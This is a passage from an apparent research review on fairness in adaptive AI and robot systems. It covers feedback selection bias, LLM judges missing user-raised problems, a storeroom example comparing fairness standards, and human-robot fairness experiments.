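Another approach is to correct for who gives feedback. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) does this by topic. Suppose 80% of conversations are about letters and 20% are about coding, but half of the feedback is about coding. If 90% of the feedback on letters is positive and 60% of the feedback on coding is positive, the raw average is 75%. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives 84%.

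This works only if, within a topic, the people who give feedback are like those who don't. If novices accept bad letters without complaint, the 90% is too high and the correction makes the overall estimate worse. Developers could weight by experience as well as topic, but that doesn't help with people who never give feedback.

Having a language model judge conversations where users gave no feedback is inexpensive, but it may miss what matters to those users. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers with and without the user's feedback. The revisions made with feedback fixed significantly more of the problems that users had raised. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, model judges often preferred the one made without it.

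Liu and colleagues found a similar result. Their automated judge preferred the answer that used the feedback in 48% of comparisons when it was shown what the user had said, and in only 19% when it wasn't. They also found that training on the content of feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones, and concluded that feedback is a noisy signal. Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame the judges instead, and their argument is strong because some of their tests had known right answers. If they are correct, a judge with no feedback from the user will miss many of the failures that silent users put up with.

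The remaining option is to ask users directly. A company could pick one conversation in a thousand at random and ask the user a week later whether the letter did what they needed. Some users won't reply, and those who do may not know. But the company would learn something about people who never press a feedback button, and it could pay a small sample of users to go through their answers with an expert.

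### A direct test of who benefits

None of these studies measures whether training on feedback favours users who adapt. There is also a good argument that it might favour those who don't. If a skilled user complains that a contract summary left out the notice period, and developers train on the complaint, the next version may include it for novices who would never have noticed it was missing. Skilled users would then be testing the system for everyone else, unpaid. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether skilled users and novices need the same things.

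An experiment could test whether training on user feedback favours some users over others. Researchers would recruit several thousand people and randomly assign half of them to a short course on rewording requests and correcting answers. Everyone would then use the same chatbot for the same kinds of task and give feedback whenever they liked. The researchers would train two new versions of that chatbot on equal amounts of feedback. One would use feedback from the two groups in the proportions in which it arrived, and the other would take half from each group.

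New participants, again with and without the course, would then try the original chatbot and both new versions. Judges who didn't know which was which would check whether each answer contained what the person needed, ignoring how much the person liked it. The important number is the gap in success between people who took the course and people who didn't:

- If the gap grows only with the version trained on feedback as it arrived, the cause is who sends feedback.
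- If it grows with both new versions, changing the proportions isn't enough, and the researchers would have to look at what the feedback contains.
- If it shrinks with both, people who don't adapt are benefiting from the corrections of people who do.

The test would need about 10,500 people, or roughly 2,600 in each group for each version, to detect a change of 5 percentage points in the gap between the groups from one version to the other, if about 70% of answers succeed. A company with millions of users could find that many people much more easily than a university could. To test the effect of departures as well, the researchers would have to repeat the training several times and let people quit.

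A simulated trial would be an easy first step because Williams and colleagues have published their code. Researchers could replace the gullible and independent simulated users with some who reword a poor request and some who accept the first answer. The result would depend on how realistically the simulated users behave, and a language model asked to play a beginner may explain what it wants much more clearly than a real beginner would.

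## Fair ways to share the work of adapting

An experiment can show that one group of users adapts more than another, but designers need a standard of fairness to judge whether that is unfair. The usual standards lead to different conclusions once one partner can't change.

Suppose Maya and Tom share a storeroom that a robot restocks. Maya finds parts fastest when the robot sorts the shelves by colour, and Tom when it sorts them by size. A day under one person's preferred scheme is worth 10 to that person and 6 to the other. If Maya and Tom put parts back by different schemes, neither can find anything and the day is worth 0 to both.

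If both are flexible they can take turns, and each averages 8. If Tom is rigid and always puts parts back by size, the robot has three options:

| Robot's policy | Tom's average | Maya's average |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's scheme every day | 10 | 6 |
| Turns, whether or not Tom goes along | 5 | 3 |
| Maya's scheme every day | 0 | 0 |

A flexible Tom who pretends to be rigid gets 10 instead of 8 if the robot always follows him, and Maya drops from 8 to 6. If he knows the robot will insist on taking turns, pretending gets him only 5, so he does better by cooperating. A colour-blind Tom can't respond to that incentive, so he gets 5 whatever he intends, and Maya gets 3.

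### Five standards of fairness

*Equal results* is the easiest standard to check. Maya and Tom do the same job, so neither should end up worse off just because the other is less willing to adapt. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* (Ekpo, La and colleagues, 2025) describes how Hughes and colleagues applied this idea to simulated agents, penalising unequal outcomes to promote cooperation.

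If Tom is rigid, though, the gap between the two people is 4 under his scheme, 2 under turns and 0 under Maya's scheme. Under strict equality, the best option is therefore Maya's scheme, in which nobody finds anything. Even taking turns hurts Maya, whom equality was supposed to protect, because she gets 3 instead of 6. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Defenders of equality can answer it by discarding any option that both people would swap for another before comparing gaps, which leaves only Tom's scheme.

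Equal results can also hide unequal work. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Effort-aware Fairness*, give the example of two people with identical CVs, one of whom had to work much harder to get there. *Equal effort* is meant to deal with such cases. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) credits Huang and colleagues with a formal version, in which a person's effort is the smallest change that would bring them to a given result:

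$$\text{effort}_i(\gamma) = \Psi_i(\gamma) - t_i$$

Here t is person i's current level, for example in years of schooling, and Ψ is the level they would need to reach result γ. The rule is broken if one applicant needs two more years of schooling for an even chance of a job and a similar applicant from another group needs four. According to the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), a weakness of the rule is that one measure such as schooling seldom captures the whole difference between groups.

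Suppose that giving way in the storeroom takes Tom three times as much effort as it takes Maya. Under equal effort, he gives way one day in four and she gives way on the other three. If it were 99 times as hard for him, he would give way one day in a hundred. So the harder it is for Tom to change, the closer this standard comes to following him every day. But if he cannot change at all, his effort is zero, and Maya can match that only by never giving way either, which leaves both with nothing. This sudden jump shows that the standard breaks down at the limit, and the sensible reading is to continue the trend and follow Tom.

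John Rawls made the standard of *the best result for the worst-off* famous in political philosophy. In machine learning, Hashimoto and colleagues' training method similarly gives extra weight to the users a system serves worst. When both people are flexible, this standard picks turns, which leave the worse-off person with 8, over a single scheme, which leaves them with 6. When Tom is rigid, it picks his scheme, which leaves the worse-off person with 6, compared with 3 under turns and 0 under Maya's scheme. The standard never picks an option that is worse for everyone. Its choice depends on what the robot counts, because Maya is worse off in the storeroom but a colour-blind Tom may be worse off in the rest of the building.

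*Turns* have a practical advantage over the other standards, because the robot doesn't need to know how much each person cares. If Maya claims that her scheme is worth 100 to her, she still gets it only every other day. *Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Pope and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar rule for kinds of work, in which everyone gets an equal share of each kind, so that both opportunities and burdens are spread. If Tom can't change, turns become a formality, because Maya gets her scheme every other day but still can't find anything.

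The last standard is *equal respect for each person's stated preference*. It treats people as the best judges of their own interests, so the robot doesn't have to guess them. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) turns this standard into a measure that compares how much each person gets to do of the work they like. If Tom just likes sorting by size, his preference counts the same as Maya's, so the team alternates between their schemes. If he is colour-blind, the robot can ask both people to choose among the three remaining options, and both will choose his scheme.

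| Standard | Ranking if Tom could change | Ranking if Tom can't change |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal results** | Turns first | Maya's scheme, turns, Tom's scheme |
| **Equal effort, read strictly** | Turns first | Maya's scheme, turns, Tom's scheme |
| **Best for the worst-off** | Turns first | Tom's scheme, turns, Maya's scheme |
| **Turns** | Turns first | Turns, then the other two |
| **Equal respect for preferences** | Turns first | Tom's scheme, turns, Maya's scheme |

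(The middle column assumes that Tom goes along with turns once he sees that the robot means it.)

So the choice of standard matters much less than knowing why Tom refuses. If the robot can't find out, Maya and Tom may reasonably want different policies. Let q be the chance that someone who refuses can't change. Insisting on turns gives Maya 3q + 8(1 − q) on average. If q is below 40%, this is more than the 6 she gets from following Tom. But if Tom can't change, he loses half of what he would otherwise have.

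### How people react when a machine treats them unequally

Those rankings come from arithmetic, and people may not agree with them. Most of the evidence is about robots that divide help, turns or materials between two people, which only roughly resembles dividing the work of adapting.

In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2018), 124 people worked in pairs to build towers from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm, secretly steered by an experimenter, gave the two people either 10 blocks each or 13 and 7. Pairs with equal shares rated their relationship with each other at 6.16 out of 7, and pairs with unequal shares rated it at 5.65. The towers were not reliably different in height. So how the robot divided the blocks affected how the two people felt about each other, even though it was just an arm that moved blocks. Money may explain part of this, because the experimenters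 paid a bonus according to blocks placed, and people with unequal shares had just received $6 and $2 when they answered the questions. The published scores are averages for each pair, so they don't show whether the person with 7 blocks was the unhappy one.

In a Tetris experiment with 282 players, Claure and co-authors tested something close to a guaranteed minimum for the worse-off (*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*). Weaker players trusted the system more when it guaranteed each person a third of the turns than when it guaranteed a quarter (p = 0.037). Strict alternation did no better than the one-third guarantee. With the one-quarter guarantee, weaker players rated the fairness of their own share at 3.97 out of 7, while stronger players rated theirs at 4.82. Giving the stronger player more turns didn't raise team scores, possibly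 because weaker players tended to score less per turn when they got fewer turns. A guaranteed minimum therefore seems to provide most of the benefit of alternation while leaving the robot some freedom.

The person who gets more is affected as well. Claure reports that people who receive more from a machine feel empowered over their teammates.

People's judgments of one kind of fairness can depend on another. In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, Chang, Trafton and colleagues (2021) showed 95 people a one-minute animation of a robot and two workers getting a restaurant ready. The robot and the workers did six tasks each, so workloads were always equal. The researchers varied whether the robot spent equal time alongside both workers, and whether both workers got to do equally many of the tasks they were best at. Asked only about the fairness of the robot's time, viewers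 gave it 5.59 out of 7 when it was equal and 4.17 when it wasn't. Their rating of the robot's time also fell, from 5.33 to 4.51, when the workers didn't get equally many of the tasks they were best at. A system that gets one kind of fairness right can therefore still look unfair because of another kind it wasn't asked to track.

Help can also be unwelcome. One viewer thought the robot had been unfair to Chris, the person it helped, because it took the boxes he was good at moving and left him with other jobs.

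People's position in the team also seems to affect what they consider fair. In a 2025 study, Chang and colleagues had six people decorate virtual biscuits alongside a partner that was actually a program. One version of the robot that allocated the work tried to even out how much each person did of what they were good at and liked. By the researchers' own measure, it should have scored 7 out of 7 for fairness, but participants rated it 3.33. They rated a version that considered only output 2.67. The most capable participants wanted more of the work they were best at. Observers in the restaurant study had liked balanced use of strengths, but they had no stake in the result. Six people are too few to settle this, but their ratings show that a formula for fairness can differ widely from how fair an allocation feels to the people doing the work.

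Expectations and timing also affect how fair people think a robot is. In *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot*, Claure, Narcomey and colleagues (2026) had 40 people play the arcade game Space Invaders against one robot while a second robot helped either side. Fairness ratings averaged 3.35 out of 5 when the help was even throughout. When the help was uneven for the first minute, ratings fell to 1.92 halfway through and recovered only to 2.22 after a minute of even help. People didn't rate the helper reliably higher when it favoured them.

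In a second experiment, 36 pairs of people each played for their own bonus, and the robot announced aloud whether it would support both equally, support whoever was behind, or favour one person. People rated favouritism at 2.87 and the other two policies at 3.71. The gap was largest among people who had expected even-handedness and knew how the game had ended, who rated favouritism at 2.11 and the other policies at 3.85. In the storeroom, following a colour-blind Tom is a case of helping whoever is behind. The published results don't show whether people rated that policy differently from equal help, because the researchers counted both as unbiased and pooled them.

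If Tom can't adapt, people may also blame him less. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the first game, drew on a theory from workplace research. According to the theory, people call something unfair when they are worse off, someone could have acted differently, and the act broke a moral rule. The first and third conditions predicted players' ratings better than all three together, so whether the robot could have acted otherwise added little. Nobody has run the equivalent test on a human colleague who can't change.

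### Taking skill into account

Some researchers reply to the complaints of capable people by making shares proportional to what each person puts in. The psychologist J. Stacy Adams called a division equitable when

$$\frac{\text{Maya's outcomes}}{\text{Maya's inputs}} = \frac{\text{Tom's outcomes}}{\text{Tom's inputs}}$$

Chang and colleagues built this into a new version of the biscuit robot, which weighted output at 70% and equity at 30%. They used people's skills as the inputs and the amount of work they liked as the outcomes. Seven new people tried it, each as the more capable member of the team. They rated it 5.14 for respecting preferences, compared with 3.71 for the robot that optimized only for output, and the teams decorated 14.45 biscuits instead of 16.30. Ratings of overall fairness were about the same (5.00 and 4.86). Four people were asked which robot they would work with next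 time, and they split evenly.

Equity is an awkward standard for someone who can't change, because the inability counts against them whether inputs are measured by skill or by effort. If Tom can use only one scheme, he has put in less skill than Maya and deserves less. Maya also deserves more if effort is the measure, because she gives way every day.

Ekpo and colleagues combine skill with workload instead. In their simulated hospital, three agents learn to give chest compressions and rescue breaths, and the designers subtract a penalty from the team's reward:

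$$\text{penalty} \propto w\,L_1 + (1 - w)\,L_2$$

L₁ measures how unevenly the tasks are spread, and L₂ measures how far the agents who did the tasks fall short of the most skilled agent available for each. In a version with two workers and ten tasks, suppose one worker can't do any of the tasks. Giving all ten to the other worker makes L₁ 0.5 and L₂ 0. Splitting them equally makes L₁ 0 and L₂ 0.5. With w at 0.7, the penalty is 0.35 for the first allocation and 0.15 for the equal split, so the equal split looks fairer although half of the work will fail. The reward for finishing the job favors giving all ten tasks to the able worker, but the fairness term alone doesn't protect the person who can't change, whereas a hard rule against assigning anyone an impossible task would.

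In one comparison, agents trained with the combined penalty succeeded in 13% of attempts, compared with 6% for agents trained with a penalty based on workload alone. The paper's formula uses w to weight workload, but its results describe the 0.7 setting as a weight on skill, so it isn't clear which mixture did better. An older method that only discourages agents from straying far from the average amount of work reached 15% in the same comparison. With a strong fairness penalty, the older method averaged 43% and the combined penalty 11%, although the older method's results varied enormously across its four training runs. Matching work to skill is a sensible aim, but these results are thin evidence that the formula achieves it.

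### Letting the machine take on the cost

All the options so far require someone to adapt. The robot could instead print both a size and a colour name on every label and keep an index that people can search by either one. If the busier labels slow each person down by an amount worth 1, Maya and Tom each get 9, which is more than either gets by taking turns. This works whether or not Tom can see colours, and it leaves a flexible person little to gain by pretending to be inflexible. Ability-based design applies the same principle to whole interfaces.

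People seem to give a machine credit for working hard at a task that isn't its strength. In a 2020 experiment by Chang and colleagues, 30 people sorted objects with a robot that was better at arithmetic than at handling things. When the robot worked hard at the handling, people rated it 27% fairer. The experiment doesn't show whether they liked the effort or simply had less to do.

But the company has to pay for the second index, and it may pass that cost on to customers who never needed it. A rigid Tom who was getting 10 now gets 9. A system that adapts on someone's behalf can also guess wrong, as GPT-4 did when it rewrote people's requests for pictures. So the person should be able to see what the system changed and switch off the adapting.

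### Asking first, and keeping the answer open

When the machine can't do all the adapting itself, it should ask why someone isn't changing. If a robot asks "Do you mind if we use colours?", obliging people who do mind will say no and end up doing the adapting. "Can you tell these two labels apart?" is easier to answer honestly. Elavsky and colleagues took this approach to chart settings, starting from complaints such as being unable to read the text instead of sorting the options by type of disability. Tom can then get what he needs without naming a condition.

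Questions take time, and someone who wants size labels can give a false answer to get them. Some people can't answer, or have good reasons not to tell an employer's machine about their eyesight. A default that works without an answer is safer for them, even if it is slower for everybody.

The robot's conclusions should be open to change. After two refusals, the table-carrying robot's mean estimate of α was 0.17. If that estimate moved a quarter of the way back to its starting value of 0.5 each week, it would reach 0.25, then 0.31, then 0.36. For the joystick arm, a probe was worthwhile above 0.32. With the same threshold, the table-carrying robot would try again in the third week, in case the person had learned something or changed their mind. But if Tom were colour-blind, this rule would waste another of his days every few weeks. What people have said they can't do therefore shouldn't fade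 in the same way as a guess about what they are willing to do.

Showing people the system's estimate of their willingness to adapt lets them correct it, and plain sentences should be enough. When the Space Invaders robot explained its policy aloud and announced each switch, people identified the policy correctly 86% of the time. The storeroom robot could tell Tom that it sorts by size because he put parts back that way twice, and ask whether to continue. But Tom would also learn from this that refusing twice is enough to make the robot do things his way. And if his manager can read the explanation, a guess about his flexibility could appear in his appraisal. The person concerned should see the record, and others should see it only if that person agrees.

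### Paying back the person who gives way

If the robot has to follow Tom, it can still keep track of how much Maya loses. She loses 2 a day compared with taking turns, and she could get that back through first choice of shifts or more of the robot's help. As before, who should make up for her loss depends on why Tom doesn't change.

| Who compensates Maya | Tom | Maya | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
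| Nobody | 10 | 6 | Maya bears the whole cost |
| Tom | 8 | 8 | Pretending gains nothing, but a colour-blind Tom pays for his eyesight |
| Their employer | 10 | 8 | Neither loses, but pretending still gains Tom 2 |

Maya is the person most likely to notice if Tom is only pretending he can't change, but in the last case she no longer has a reason to complain to the employer. It may still be the best arrangement when someone really can't change, because the burden falls on neither of them. Jung and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful about how Maya is compensated. A robot that visibly does more for her may strain her relationship with Tom unless both know the reason. Nobody has tested how much an explanation helps.

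Chatbot companies could do something similar, for instance by not counting rewordings against a user's message limit. That would help people who reword a lot, but not those who adapt before they type anything, say by writing in their second language, because that work produces no extra messages to count.

### Checking results against effort

An audit that compares only how often each group succeeds will miss the work behind the successes. These made-up figures describe two groups of chatbot users:

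| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Got what they needed in the end** | 80% | 80% |
| **Got it from the first request** | 70% | 40% |
| **Average number of requests** | 1.3 | 2.4 |

The groups get equal results overall. But Nguyen and colleagues propose that people who have made similar efforts should get similar results whatever group they belong to. The system fails this test because people who changed nothing get different results in each group (70% and 40%). In a preregistered experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also found that people judging fairness paid more attention to how someone's record had changed over time than to its total, so an audit that compares people by effort fits how people think about fairness.

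Measuring effort is harder than counting messages. Nguyen and colleagues borrow from physics and define effort as *inertia* times *acceleration*. Inertia is the disadvantages outside a person's control, such as childhood poverty, and acceleration is how fast their record is improving. Because the two are multiplied, someone whose record can't improve scores zero for effort, however large their disadvantage, and an auditor using this formula would class them with people who never tried.

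Counting how often users reword their requests also misses people who leave after a bad first answer. An auditor would have to recruit disabled users and beginners instead of waiting for them to appear in the records. Recruiting them costs money, and the data could reveal that someone has a disability. Group totals are enough for the audit, so the company can delete the rest.

### Is it fair to treat people by temperament?

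Many people would object on principle to an AI system that gives Tom his way because he seems stubborn. He and Maya do the same work, yet the system rewards his stubbornness and makes Maya do more of the adapting because she is obliging. Neither of them agreed to be assessed. The assessment may well be wrong, too, because someone who won't change in one task may change readily in the next. And obliging people might be the last to find out how they are being treated, because they don't push.

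Defenders of adaptive systems can reply that treating everyone alike is also unfair. A robot that insists on taking turns with everyone gives Tom 8 if he is flexible but only 5 if he is colour-blind. A common principle in machine learning is that similar people should get similar results, but it doesn't specify which similarities count. The ability to tell red from green clearly counts when the shelves are sorted by colour.

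That reply works for ability and for needs that people have stated, but not for temperament. How readily Maya gives in is a poor guide to how much she loses by it, so α shouldn't decide whose preference wins over the long run. The robot can still use α to decide what to do on a given day. If Tom is certain to put parts back by size this morning, sorting by colour helps no one, and the robot may as well follow him and record that Maya should get her way another day. With a stranger it will never meet again, the robot can't make up for this later. The next best thing is to ask both people before starting and, if they want different things and both could manage either, toss a coin.
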